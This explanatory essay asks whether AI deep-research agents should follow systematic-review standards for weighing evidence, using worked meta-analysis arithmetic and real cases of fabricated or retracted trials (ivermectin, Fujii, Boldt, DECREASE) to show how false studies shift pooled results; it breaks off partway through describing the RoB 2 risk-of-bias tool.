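# Should AI research agents follow systematic review standards for weighing evidence?

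## What do systematic reviewers and AI research agents do with a study?

In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies they can find on one question, judge how far to trust each one, and combine the results using a method they specified in advance. Doctors, drug regulators and guideline committees rely on these reviews because single studies often disagree. An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that does outwardly similar work. It plans searches, reads sources over many steps and writes a conclusion with citations. Companies have offered such agents, often under the name "deep research", since late 2024.

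Systematic reviewers and AI research agents both work from published papers. Some of these papers are wrong, and a few describe trials that never took place. Medical researchers have developed four kinds of check against unreliable studies: risk-of-bias assessment, certainty grading, retraction checking and trustworthiness screening. Whether agents can and should run the same checks depends first on what they do with a study after finding it.

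### How a systematic review works

Many of the written rules come from Cochrane, a non-profit network founded in 1993. Its reviews underpin many World Health Organization guidelines, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024).

Before starting a review, reviewers publish a protocol that sets out the question (which patients, which treatment, compared with what, judged by which outcomes), which studies will count, and how they will search for, appraise and pool them. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) explains that the protocol comes first because people who already know the findings may let that knowledge influence their choice of rules.

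The team then searches for every study that fits the rules, in any language, published or not. According to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* (2026), two or three people may have to screen tens of thousands of titles and abstracts. They then read the promising papers in full. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* requires at least two people to judge each study independently, with a procedure agreed beforehand for settling disagreements. Duplicate work catches mistakes, so Cochrane refuses any review that one person proposes to write alone.

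The reviewers copy the numbers from each included trial, such as how many people were in each group and how many of them had a heart attack. They also appraise the trial's methods. Cochrane's instructions to authors again call for two people working separately, and for a third to resolve conflicts. If the trials are similar enough, the team does a meta-analysis, which statistically combines their results into one estimate. Finally, the team rates how much confidence that estimate deserves. Most teams use GRADE, a system with four levels from high to very low.

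Systematic reviews are slow, which is why there is interest in automating them. The New Republic reports that a typical medical review takes 10 to 14 months, while Cumpston and colleagues write that a full one often takes more than two years after its protocol is published. In November 2025, Cochrane and three other evidence-synthesis organisations issued a joint statement on the use of AI in reviews, in which they hold human reviewers responsible for whatever the tools produce.

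### How an AI research agent works

An AI research agent does some of the same work in minutes. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), written for a medical readership, describes a loop in which the system plans, searches, retrieves, reads, synthesises and cites, with a typical run lasting 5 to 30 minutes. An agent repeats this loop many times, using what it reads to decide what to search for next, whereas an ordinary chatbot with web access usually searches once and answers. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), the agent continues until it can write a report with sufficient confidence. Some developers divide the work among several agents. In Anthropic's system, the main example in the survey *Deep Research* (2025), a lead agent plans the work and sends several worker agents to search different parts of the question at once.

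*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that can search the web, fetch a page, or stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the text of a page. The fetched texts form an evidence pool *D*, and the model writes its report from the question *q* and that pool, so *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*). The paper scores reports on whether their claims match the pool, whether they are consistent across sources, and whether they complete the task. A report could score perfectly on all three and still rest on an invented trial, because its claims are checked only against the pool, which contains that trial.

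Set beside the steps of a review, the usual loop has some obvious holes.

| Step | Systematic reviewers | Typical AI research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Publish question, eligibility rules and methods in advance | Plans its own search and revises the plan as it reads |
| Search | Several databases, any language, unpublished work included | Web search, mostly over freely available pages |
| Selection | Two people judge each candidate and record exclusions | Keeps some sources, with no record of those it dropped |
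| Extraction | Two people copy the numbers from each trial | Summarises in prose, often without tracing each figure to its place |
| Appraisal | Two people apply a risk-of-bias tool | No fixed step |
| Pooling | Meta-analysis by the planned method | Describes the studies, or repeats a pooled result from a published review |
| Grading | A certainty rating for each main outcome | No fixed step; confidence shows only in the wording |

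The entries on selection and extraction follow *ReviewPilot*, in which Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise deep research tools for keeping no record of excluded studies or of where extracted values come from. Their own system gives a reason for each screening decision and a source for each value. When they ran it with three language models and compared it with expert reviews in epidemiology, its best F1 scores were 0.776 for screening and 0.788 for extraction. F1 penalises both misses and false inclusions, and a perfect score is 1.

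On pooling, Wong and colleagues cite a test in which deep research products from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google, and the agent Manus, tried to reproduce a published review of myopia risk. The OpenAI and Perplexity products could find eligible studies and were generally accurate on descriptive data, but none of the four could carry out a genuine meta-analysis. These were 2025 products, and Wong and colleagues mention no repeat with later ones. The result is probably out of date, since any current model that can run code can easily do the arithmetic of pooling.

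The lack of appraisal and grading looks more like a design omission. *PARIS* (November 2026) describes a team of agents that follows PRISMA 2020, the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews. Its developers checked the system against the checklist item by item and found strong support for searching and selecting studies, but none for appraising them or assessing the certainty of the evidence. Their table lists risk-of-bias assessment as "Not implemented". Because this system was built specifically for systematic reviews, a general-purpose agent is unlikely to do better unless prompted.

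Long lists of citations make the omission easy to miss. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted 113 links per question from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent and 41 from OpenAI's. About 13% and 3.5% of those links, respectively, were dead and had no record in the Internet Archive, so they had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, only as chat models with search. With a link-checking tool, those models cut their dead links to under 1%. Link checking is an effective fix for invented references, but it would not detect a fabricated trial in a real journal, because the link to that paper works.

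### What one false trial does to a pooled result

A meta-analysis is a weighted average, so the damage a false trial can do depends on how the trials are weighted. Trials of a treatment often report a risk ratio, which is the risk of a bad outcome in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. A value of 1 means no difference, and 0.78 means the risk is 22% lower. Statisticians typically analyse the logarithms of these ratios, which puts a halving and a doubling of risk at equal distances from zero. Each trial also has a standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to have moved its result and is smaller for large trials.

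The commonest simple method, inverse-variance pooling, gives each trial a weight of one over its squared standard error. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, write the pooled estimate as

$$\frac{\sum Y_i \,(1/SE_i^2)}{\sum (1/SE_i^2)}$$

where *Y* is a trial's result, here its log risk ratio, and *SE* its standard error. The standard error of the pooled result is one over the square root of the summed weights.

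Take three honest trials of a treatment that does nothing, and add a fourth that somebody made up. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Trial | Log risk ratio | Risk ratio | Standard error | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 25 | 27% |
| B, honest | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 16 | 18% |
| C, honest | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 25 | 27% |
| D, fabricated | −0.90 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 25 | 27% |

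The genuine trials have a summed weight of 66 and pool to a log risk ratio of −0.005, with a standard error of 0.123. This corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) from 0.78 to 1.27. These trials show no effect. Including trial D raises the summed weight to 91 and lowers the pooled log risk ratio to −0.251. The risk ratio is now 0.78, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.96. The whole interval lies below 1, so the treatment appears to work. The formula gives trial D the same weight whether or not it had any patients, because the weight is calculated from the standard error, which its author chose along with the result.

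The fake trial does make the results visibly inconsistent. Trials that estimate the same effect should differ only by chance, and any spread beyond that is called heterogeneity. Reviewers measure it by squaring each trial's distance from the pooled result, multiplying by the trial's weight and adding these up. The total for these four trials is 14.7, whereas chance alone would give about 3. I² is the percentage of the variability that reflects heterogeneity rather than chance, which here is (14.7 − 3) / 14.7, or about 80%. Deeks and colleagues, in a rough guide, describe anything above 75% as "considerable" heterogeneity. Without the fake trial, I² is zero.

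The reviewer's next step depends partly on the model. The calculation above is a fixed-effect analysis, and its confidence interval ordinarily assumes that every trial estimates one common effect. In a random-effects analysis, the reviewer assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial, estimates how much, and adds that variance to each trial's own. The simplest method, DerSimonian-Laird, gives an extra variance of 0.17 here, several times each trial's own variance. The interval widens to 0.50 to 1.24, and the apparent benefit is no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's software now prompts users in this situation towards the more cautious Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman interval, which is roughly 0.38 to 1.61 with the same variance estimate.

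This helps less than it seems to. The central estimate has hardly moved. It is still 0.79, when it would be 0.99 without the fake, and trial D still carries about a quarter of the weight. Random-effects pooling averages over the disagreement between trials, whatever its cause. Deeks and colleagues note that it gives the right average only if the biases in the trials are symmetrical, some too high and some too low, and a forger has little reason to make them so. Reviewers also might not have chosen this model. Deeks and colleagues make no universal recommendation between the fixed-effect and random-effects models, and they warn against choosing on the basis of a test for heterogeneity.

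A more careful forger would leave a fainter mark. Suppose trial D claimed a smaller benefit, a log risk ratio of −0.40, from a larger trial with a standard error of 0.12. The fixed-effect result would be 0.81, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.96, about as persuasive as before. But I² would be only 45%, which in the same guide may mean moderate heterogeneity and which honest trials of differing patients and doses could easily produce. (A random-effects interval would again include 1.)

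Deeks and colleagues advise against excluding studies because of their results, since almost any study has some feature that could serve as an excuse. They recommend a sensitivity analysis, which here means running the analysis with and without trial D, the outlier, and reporting both results. Readers would then see that the conclusion depends on trial D, but they still wouldn't know which result to believe, because an outlier may also be the only trial that used an adequate dose. Reviewers would need a reason other than its result to exclude trial D permanently.

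An agent that never pools results is no safer. If it reads the four papers, it may be swayed by trial D, which has the most striking abstract. If it repeats the 0.78 from a published meta-analysis, it relies on the false trial without having read it.

### Biased, mistaken and fabricated studies

Trial D's result is far from the truth, and so are the results of many honest trials. Cochrane's older handbook defines bias as a systematic error, or deviation from the truth, in results or inferences. Suppose doctors in a trial know who is getting the drug and, without noticing, record those patients' symptoms as milder than they are. The trial took place and the patients were real, but the result makes the drug look better than it is. Chance error, by contrast, can fall in either direction and shrinks as trials grow.

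An honest error is a mistake in handling real data. Deeks and colleagues give the example of entering standard errors in place of standard deviations, which measure how much individual patients vary. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of a group's average is a tenth of the standard deviation, so the mix-up makes the trial look ten times as precise and multiplies its weight by 100 until someone corrects the entry.

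Fabrication means that somebody invented or altered the data. A wholly fabricated trial contains no real measurements to correct for bias, so its proper weight is zero. Discounting it is not enough, because even at half its normal weight, trial D would lower the pooled risk ratio to 0.86.

Reviewers judge a trial's risk of bias from the paper. As Guyatt and Busse note in *Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials*, "we only ever know what was reported", not what the researchers did. Reviewers will therefore mark down an honest team's trial for reporting that it lost track of a fifth of its patients, while someone inventing a trial can simply write that randomisation was flawless and follow-up was complete.

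It is often hard to tell fraud from error without inside knowledge of a study. Impossible numbers in a table may come from either fraud or a muddled spreadsheet. Cochrane therefore uses the term "problematic study" for any study that raises serious questions about whether its data or findings can be trusted, whatever the cause. Its editorial *When beauty is but skin deep* (2021) said that reviewers then had no agreed definition of such a study and no validated way to find one.

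Reviewers ask a different question in each of the four checks. When they assess risk of bias, they ask whether flaws in a trial's design, conduct or reporting could have pushed its result away from the truth, assuming the trial happened as described. When they grade certainty, they ask how confident they can be that the pooled estimate from all the trials is close to the true effect. When they check for retractions, they ask whether a journal has withdrawn the paper or published a warning about it; Cochrane's policy is to list retracted studies as excluded. When they screen for trustworthiness, they ask whether the data are authentic, which they may do before any journal has investigated.

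## How far have fabricated trials shifted meta-analyses?

Trial D and the three honest trials alongside it were hypothetical, but for at least four real treatments, researchers have published pooled results with and without trials that were found to be false or seriously suspect. The evidence of fabrication is overwhelming for one anaesthetist's anti-nausea trials, but some of the heart and intensive-care trials are suspect only because later work by the researchers who ran them was discredited.

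### Ivermectin for COVID-19

Ivermectin is a cheap antiparasitic drug that some doctors hoped would treat COVID-19. An Egyptian team led by Ahmed Elgazzar reported a randomised trial of it in a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, this was one of the largest trials of the drug at the time. The trial reported a fall in deaths of more than 90%, and many early meta-analyses included it.

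Two meta-analyses of ivermectin for COVID-19 came out within weeks of each other in mid-2021. Bryant and colleagues' *Ivermectin for Prevention and Treatment of COVID-19 Infection* (2021) covered 24 trials with 3,406 participants and, according to its subtitle, was meant to inform clinical guidelines. Andrew Hill and colleagues' *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2021) also covered 24 trials. In its 11 trials of moderate or severe infection, 35 of 1,064 patients on ivermectin died, against 93 of 1,063 in the comparison groups. The pooled risk ratio was 0.44, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.77, so ivermectin appeared to more than halve the risk of death.

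On 14 July 2021 the website hosting Elgazzar's preprint withdrew it over plagiarism and anomalies in the dataset. Hill explains in a note added to the preprint version of the meta-analysis that the meta-analysis received an expression of concern on 9 August and was then retracted and revised. The main analysis in the revised version excludes all studies at high risk of bias. Its risk ratio is 0.90, and the effect on survival is no longer statistically significant.

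Hill's later reanalysis, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), sorted the trials by risk of bias and, where possible, by checks on their raw data. The potentially fraudulent study had a risk ratio of 0.08 (interval 0.02 to 0.35), while the trials at low risk of bias had a pooled risk ratio of 0.96 (interval 0.56 to 1.66).

Elgazzar's trial explains only part of the rise in the pooled risk ratio from 0.44 to 0.90, because the revised analysis also dropped other weak trials. For a rough estimate of its share, the trial's published confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.35 implies a standard error of about 0.73 on the log scale. If Hill's original figure were a simple inverse-variance average, the trial would have had about 15% of the weight, and removing it would raise the pooled risk ratio to about 0.6, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 1.1. So this one trial may have been enough to make an uncertain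 result statistically significant, but ordinary weak studies probably accounted for much of the remaining apparent benefit.

Some reviewers handled the withdrawal less openly than Hill. Kory and colleagues recalculated the results of their own favourable review without Elgazzar and announced that the results were largely unaffected. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* points out that they had also added three new studies and removed another without declaring it. The recalculation therefore does not show the effect of removing Elgazzar alone. Cruciani and colleagues wrote in a *Correction* to their own review that they had not known of the withdrawal when they submitted the manuscript in August 2021.

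The original and revised versions of Hill's paper have the same title. PubMed shows the revised abstract, while Epistemonikos, a database of systematic reviews, has the original, which reports a 56% reduction in deaths. An AI research agent that searches by title could find either abstract.

The effect of these meta-analyses on practice is hard to separate from everything else that promoted the drug. In a 2022 blog post for NEJM, the journal editor who had invited Hill's paper recalled judging at the time that the data were not yet "practice changing" and supporting the US treatment guidelines, which advised against ivermectin. The World Health Organization and the Infectious Diseases Society of America did not recommend it either, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ivermectin for treatment of COVID-19*, although Brazil's health ministry included it in its COVID-19 guidelines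 and many people took it without a prescription. Peru recommended the drug, but Lurie, in *Beyond the Curve*, traces that advice partly to a different preprint, which claimed data on 1,408 patients in 169 hospitals. Its authors retracted it after questions about whether the database was authentic, and Peru then withdrew the advice. *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics* reports that the updated Cochrane review found no reliable evidence in ivermectin's favour.

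### Fujii's anti-nausea trials

Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published many trials of granisetron, a drug used to prevent nausea and vomiting after surgery. In 2018, a journal retracted several of his papers, citing "overwhelming evidence of fabrication" in its *Retraction notice to "Treatment of postoperative emetic symptoms with granisetron"*. The distributions of many variables could not have arisen by chance, and his institutions could not vouch for the data.

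In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) recomputed a comparison of granisetron and droperidol from a 2006 review led by John Carlisle. With all 19 trials, the risk ratio for nausea was 1.36 (interval 1.05 to 1.77), so patients on droperidol appeared 36% more likely to have nausea. Journals have since retracted 16 of those trials. The remaining three give a pooled risk ratio of 0.94 (interval 0.67 to 1.33).

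The estimate moved from one side of 1 to the other, but three trials cannot show that droperidol is the better drug. The new interval runs from a third less nausea to a third more. Without the retracted trials, doctors do not know which drug works better, a question that 19 trials had appeared to settle.

When most of the trials on a question are false, the genuine ones may look like outliers, and a reviewer who distrusts outliers could discard them. This problem also differs from the one with trial D, which stood out because its results conflicted with those of three genuine trials.

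The direct effect on guidelines seems to have been small. Xu and colleagues found that the Society for Ambulatory Anesthesia's 2014 guideline drew on Carlisle's review but did not use the nausea comparison. But the guideline described the safety of antiemetics as well established, based partly on "valid meta-analyses". One of the review's safety comparisons, of dizziness on droperidol and on placebo, included eight trials, all of which have been retracted.

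### Boldt's starch trials

Critically ill patients often need fluid through a drip to keep enough blood circulating. Doctors have used hydroxyethyl starch for this instead of salt solutions, gelatin or the blood protein albumin. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, ran several trials of the starch before journals retracted much of his later work for misconduct.

Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues (2013), in *Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury*, reviewed 38 trials comparing starch with other fluids. Among the 10,880 patients in studies with mortality data, the risk ratio for death was 1.07, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.14. Seven of the trials, with 590 patients (about 5%), were Boldt's. Excluding them raised the risk ratio to 1.09 and moved the interval to 1.02 to 1.17, so its lower limit was no longer 1.00. The estimated number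 of extra deaths rose from 12 to 15 per 1,000 patients.

Excluding the seven trials moved the estimate by only 0.02, and both versions suggest a small harm. But a reader who goes by statistical significance would report no clear effect on deaths with the trials included and a significant increase without them. *Hydroxyethyl starch more harm than good*, from the UK's Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, reports "clear evidence" of more deaths and kidney injury after the exclusion. In that analysis, starch raised the risk of kidney failure by 27% and the use of dialysis and similar treatment by 32%.

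Excluding the trials was also a judgement call. Nobody had retracted them, because they dated from before 1999, the earliest year the misconduct inquiry covered, as MDedge reported. Zarychanski's team left them out because of Boldt's later misconduct. An earlier review by the team, *Renal outcomes and mortality following hydroxyethyl starch resuscitation of critically ill patients*, had included the same number of Boldt's studies, and the journal's editors attached a warning to read it "with extreme caution" until a new analysis appeared.

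Starch was in routine use when the 2013 review came out. Boldt's trials were probably only part of the reason. *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* says that the case affected the clinical controversy, but that many people attribute the drug's popularity to successful marketing. In 2018 a safety committee of the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending the marketing authorisations for starch solutions across Europe, and the agency's coordination group endorsed the recommendation. Laake, Tønnessen and colleagues (2018) backed the suspension on behalf of Scandinavian anaesthetists in *The SSAI fully supports the suspension of hydroxyethyl-starch solutions*.

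### The DECREASE trials of beta-blockers

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure, and doctors hoped that giving them around the time of an operation would prevent heart attacks. Don Poldermans, a Dutch researcher, led a series of trials called DECREASE that seemed to confirm this. The first, published in 1999, had only 112 patients, and the team stopped it early because the survival benefit looked overwhelming. The fourth, published in 2009, had 1,066. An inquiry at Poldermans's hospital later found serious flaws in the trials it could examine, including a fictitious dataset in one. It did not examine the first trial, which was too old to be within its scope.

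When the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association rewrote their guideline on surgery in 2014, they asked an independent committee how much the evidence on beta blockers depended on Poldermans's trials. *Perioperative Beta Blockade in Noncardiac Surgery* (Wijeysundera, Duncan and colleagues, 2014) pooled 16 randomised trials with 11,963 patients for deaths within 30 days. With Poldermans's two eligible DECREASE trials included, the risk ratio was 0.96 (confidence interval 0.62 to 1.47), which looks like no effect. Those two trials alone gave 0.42. The other trials gave 1.30 (1.03 to 1.63), so beta blockers appeared to increase deaths.

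The result is almost the same in a narrower selection of trials. In nine trials outside the DECREASE series that started a course of beta-blockers before surgery, 162 of 5,264 patients on the drugs died, compared with 129 of 5,265 on placebo. That is a 27% increase in the risk of death, with a confidence interval from 1% to 60%.

The two DECREASE trials had only a tenth of the patients in the 2014 review, and the statistical model explains much of their surprising influence on the result. Wijeysundera and colleagues used a random-effects analysis, which adds variance to every trial and so gives small trials more weight relative to large ones. A simple inverse-variance average of the two published subgroup results would be about 1.2, with the lower end of its interval close to 1. The random-effects model looks more cautious about finding a benefit, but here it made a harm harder to detect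 by giving the suspect trials more weight.

The distortion was also confined to some outcomes. The risk ratio for non-fatal heart attacks was 0.68 with the DECREASE trials and 0.72 without them. For non-fatal strokes it was 1.79 with them and 1.86 without. So the reduction in heart attacks and the increase in strokes did not depend on the DECREASE trials. Wijeysundera and colleagues estimated that, for every 1,000 patients at typical risk, beta-blockers would prevent 17 non-fatal heart attacks while causing 6 extra deaths and 4 extra non-fatal strokes.

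One large trial, POISE-1, supplied about 80% of the mortality data outside DECREASE, and critics objected that its patients started on a high dose shortly before surgery. The remaining small trials give an estimate in the same direction (1.17), but with an interval from 0.70 to 1.94. In all the trials outside DECREASE, patients started the drug a day or less before surgery. Starting earlier might be safer, but excluding Poldermans's work leaves almost no trial evidence either way.

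DECREASE had a traceable effect on medical practice. After the first trial, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality called beta-blockers around surgery a clear opportunity to improve safety. The National Quality Forum then put them on its list of 30 safe practices, and other American bodies began to measure quality of care partly by beta-blocker use, according to *Quantity Over Quality*. The American guideline had first recommended the drugs in 1996, before any DECREASE result, but strengthened its advice in 2002. Later editions weakened it as newer trials, especially POISE-1, failed to support it. The European Society of Cardiology's 2009 guideline also recommended the drugs. Its supporting analysis included DECREASE data and found no effect on deaths, which let the guideline's writers focus on the reduction in heart attacks.

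Later evidence agrees with the trials outside DECREASE. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications* brought together existing meta-analyses, and those at low risk of bias showed higher mortality with beta-blockers after non-cardiac surgery. It estimated one extra death for every 214 patients treated and one heart attack prevented for every 72.

### How the four cases compare

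| Treatment and outcome | Trials removed | Risk ratio with them | Risk ratio without them | Effect of the suspect trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivermectin, death | Elgazzar and others at high risk of bias | 0.44 (0.25 to 0.77) | 0.90, not significant | Created an apparent benefit |
| Droperidol against granisetron, nausea | 16 of 19 | 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77) | 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33) | Made granisetron look better |
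| Hydroxyethyl starch, death | 7, with 590 of 10,880 patients | 1.07 (1.00 to 1.14) | 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17) | Obscured a small harm |
| Beta-blockers in surgery, death | 2 of 16 | 0.96 (0.62 to 1.47) | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.63) | Hid a harm |

In two of the four cases, the suspect trials made a harmful treatment look neutral. This kind of error is easy to miss because a pooled result of "no significant effect on deaths" looks less suspicious than a dramatic benefit. An agent told to double-check only surprising claims would probably not have checked either result.

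The size of the shift is a poor guide to its importance. The ivermectin estimate shifted most, though the main international guidelines had never endorsed the drug. The beta-blocker estimate shifted less on the log scale, but giving beta-blockers was already a measure of good hospital care.

### How often retracted trials change a result

People remember these four cases because they were scandals, so the cases are weak evidence of the usual effect of a false trial. In the VITALITY project, Xu and colleagues tried to measure that effect across medicine. They collected all the retracted English-language randomised trials in humans that they could find in the Retraction Watch database up to November 2024, 1,330 in total, whatever the reason for retraction. They then traced the papers that cited these trials and kept the systematic reviews that had pooled the trials' results.

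About three quarters of the retracted trials had never appeared in a meta-analysis. The other 312 appeared in 847 reviews containing 4,095 eligible meta-analyses. Sixty trained student volunteers helped extract the data, with two groups working independently. The researchers first reproduced each original result to within about 0.01, then reran the analysis without the retracted trials. They could do this for 3,902 of the meta-analyses.

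| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the pooled effect | 8.4% | 6.8% to 10.1% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% | 14.2% to 17.9% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% | 2.5% to 5.2% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% | 13.5% to 17.9% |

These shares come from a statistical model that accounts for the same trial or review appearing many times. In about four out of five meta-analyses, neither the direction nor the significance of the result changed. The typical affected meta-analysis contained one retracted trial, about a sixth of its studies, so Fujii's 16 out of 19 is far from typical.

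Small meta-analyses were affected most. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with 10 studies as with 20 or more. Results about harms also changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%). Xu and colleagues attribute this to harmful events being rare, which makes estimates fragile, and to fewer trials reporting them. This matters for AI research agents because users often ask about one side effect of one drug, and the only available meta-analysis may include just a handful of trials.

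The headline figures include trivial changes in direction, such as an estimate moving from just above 1 to just below it. Removing any trial, sound or fabricated, can also make a result lose significance, because less data gives a wider confidence interval. The VITALITY study did not compare its figures with the effect of removing sound trials of similar size, so the 16% partly measures how fragile meta-analyses are in general.

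A comparison by reason for retraction might have helped to separate the two, but it appears to contain a copying error. The paper reports that significance changed in 15.7% of meta-analyses whose retracted trials had data problems and in 16.0% of the rest, which would suggest that false data made no special difference. However, all three percentages for the second group, and their intervals, are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for meta-analyses of benefits, a different and much larger set. The comparison is best ignored until somebody checks it against the data.

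Another problem is that 205 of the original 4,095 meta-analyses had every trial retracted. Xu and colleagues treat these as a special case, a change from some evidence to none, and seem to count them as changes in both direction and significance. (The dizziness comparison from Carlisle's review is among their examples.) Losing all the evidence on a question is serious, but it doesn't show that the opposite was true. Only 218 meta-analyses changed in both ways, so those with no trials left could make up most of that total. Excluding them would reduce the raw share with a change in significance from about 18% to about 13%, and the raw share with a change in direction from 10% to about 5%.

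The 218 meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents had drawn on those reviews. These documents included consensus statements, position papers and full clinical guidelines, some of them published by the World Health Organization. Their recommendations were not necessarily wrong. The guideline on nausea, for example, had not used the nausea result. A 2019 Canadian guideline on infertility advised against offering drugs such as letrozole alone in place of clomiphene. It drew on a review that compared the number of dominant follicles, the ones likely to release an egg. Removing a retracted trial changed that result from 0.40 fewer follicles with letrozole to 0.20 more, a difference that would be unlikely to overturn the advice by itself. Nobody has counted how many of the 157 documents would have to change a recommendation.

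### Why other studies found less influence

Graña Possamai and colleagues found 50 systematic reviews in 25 leading general medical journals that each included at least one retracted study, and recalculated 166 meta-analyses without the retracted studies. According to a 2025 summary by CRESS, their French research centre, statistical significance changed in 11% of the meta-analyses, and the effect size changed by at least half in 19%. In 14% of the reviews, removing the retracted studies would have changed the clinical meaning of the findings in the abstract.

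The same team also found that 96% of the recalculated estimates stayed within the original confidence intervals. This is a weak test, because an estimate can move from harmless to dangerous without leaving a wide interval. The beta-blocker result would pass, since 1.30 lies inside the original interval of 0.62 to 1.47, and so would the starch result.

Graña Possamai's team found 11%, not far from VITALITY's 16%, which falls to 13% when meta-analyses with no surviving trials are excluded. Leading journals also probably publish larger reviews, in which a single trial counts for less.

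By contrast, Fanelli, Wong and Moher found in 2021 that retractions had little influence on the 50 meta-analyses they examined, though they suggested that the impact probably varied with the context, as Avenell, Bolland and colleagues report in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*. A sample of 50 provides little information about rare events. At VITALITY's rates, one would expect about eight of the 50 to change in significance, and only two of those to change in direction as well. Part of the disagreement may also come from what each team counted. If most estimates barely move and a few move a lot, the average shift will be small even though some conclusions no longer hold.

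Avenell and colleagues took 27 retracted osteoporosis and neurology trials by a single research group and found 88 reviews and guidelines that had cited them as evidence. Two researchers judged, without recalculating the results, that the findings of 45 would probably change if the trials were removed, and that most of those changes would be substantial. That is about half, a far higher share than in either of the broad surveys, probably because prolific fabricators tend to publish repeatedly on the same few questions, so their trials end up in the same meta-analyses. For 86 of these publications, Avenell's team then emailed the authors and, in some cases, the editors. A year later, only nine of the publications had been corrected.

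The typical retracted trial does limited damage to meta-analyses, and serious damage is concentrated in small literatures where one person or group supplied much of the evidence. Even the lower estimates are a concern for an agent that answers thousands of questions. If removing the retracted trials changes the statistical significance of one in ten affected meta-analyses, an agent that repeats their published results will sometimes be wrong even though it cites them accurately. These estimates cover only meta-analyses known to contain a retracted trial, so the share among all meta-analyses must be lower.

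All three surveys counted only retracted studies, so they measure fabrication poorly. They include papers that journals withdrew for other reasons, and about 29% of VITALITY's trials had no recorded problem with their data. They also miss every false trial that no journal has withdrawn. *Beyond retractions*, a response to Xu and colleagues, calls retractions "only the tip of a much larger iceberg". Three of the four cases above illustrate this gap. VITALITY excluded preprints, so it could not have counted Elgazzar's trial. Boldt's seven starch trials had not been retracted when Zarychanski and colleagues removed them, and no inquiry had examined the first DECREASE trial. Only Fujii's trials fit the definition, and they had been in the pooled evidence for years before any journal withdrew them.

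## Does risk-of-bias assessment catch fabricated trials, and can AI do it?

Risk-of-bias assessment is the check a fabricated trial is most likely to face before a journal retracts it. RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, dates from 2019 and has been slow to replace the original 2011 tool. By 2022 its share of use had reached only 24%, according to *RoBuster* (2026), a project in which experts marked the passages relevant to bias in 41 trial reports.

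### How RoB 2 works

An assessor applies RoB 2 to one result at a time, such as deaths within 30 days, because a trial may measure deaths reliably and pain poorly. The tool has five domains, each covering one source of bias. In each domain the assessor answers a few "signalling questions", 22 in all.

| Domain | Questions | What the assessor wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation | 3 | Did chance alone decide who got which treatment? |
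| 2. Deviations from the intended treatment | 7 | Did people know who was getting what, and did care change as a result? Did the analysis keep patients in their original groups? |
| 3. Missing outcome data | 4 | Did patients drop out for reasons connected with how they were doing? |
| 4. Measurement of the outcome | 5 | Could knowledge of the treatment have swayed whoever measured the outcome? |
| 5. Selection of the reported result | 3 | Did the researchers pick the most flattering of several measurements or analyses? |

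The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, and no information. Some questions depend on earlier answers. In domain 2, for example, the assessor asks about departures from the planned treatment only if patients or staff may have known who was in which group.

A fixed rule then turns the answers in each domain into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is usually the worst of the five domain ratings, although "some concerns" in several domains can make it high risk. Assessors may override the rule's rating.

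In domain 1, the rule depends mainly on whether the researchers concealed the upcoming assignments. A doctor who can see that the next patient will get the placebo may hold off on enrolling someone who is very ill.

- If the researchers did not conceal the assignments, the domain is at high risk.
- If the report doesn't say, the rating is "some concerns", or high risk if the groups differed at the start in a way that suggests a problem.
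- If they did conceal them, the domain is at low risk, unless the sequence was not random or the groups differed suspiciously. Either of those gives "some concerns".

In the earlier worked example, trial D was fabricated and trial B was honest. Suppose trial D's report states that a statistician generated the allocation sequence by computer, and that staff enrolled each patient before telephoning a central office for the assignment. Trial B's report mentions only a computer-generated list and sealed envelopes. Each report includes a table in which the trial's two groups have similar patients.

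| Signalling question | Trial D, fabricated | Trial B, honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Was the sequence random? | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 Did the researchers conceal it until patients had enrolled? | Yes | No information |
| 1.3 Do differences between the groups suggest a problem? | No | No |
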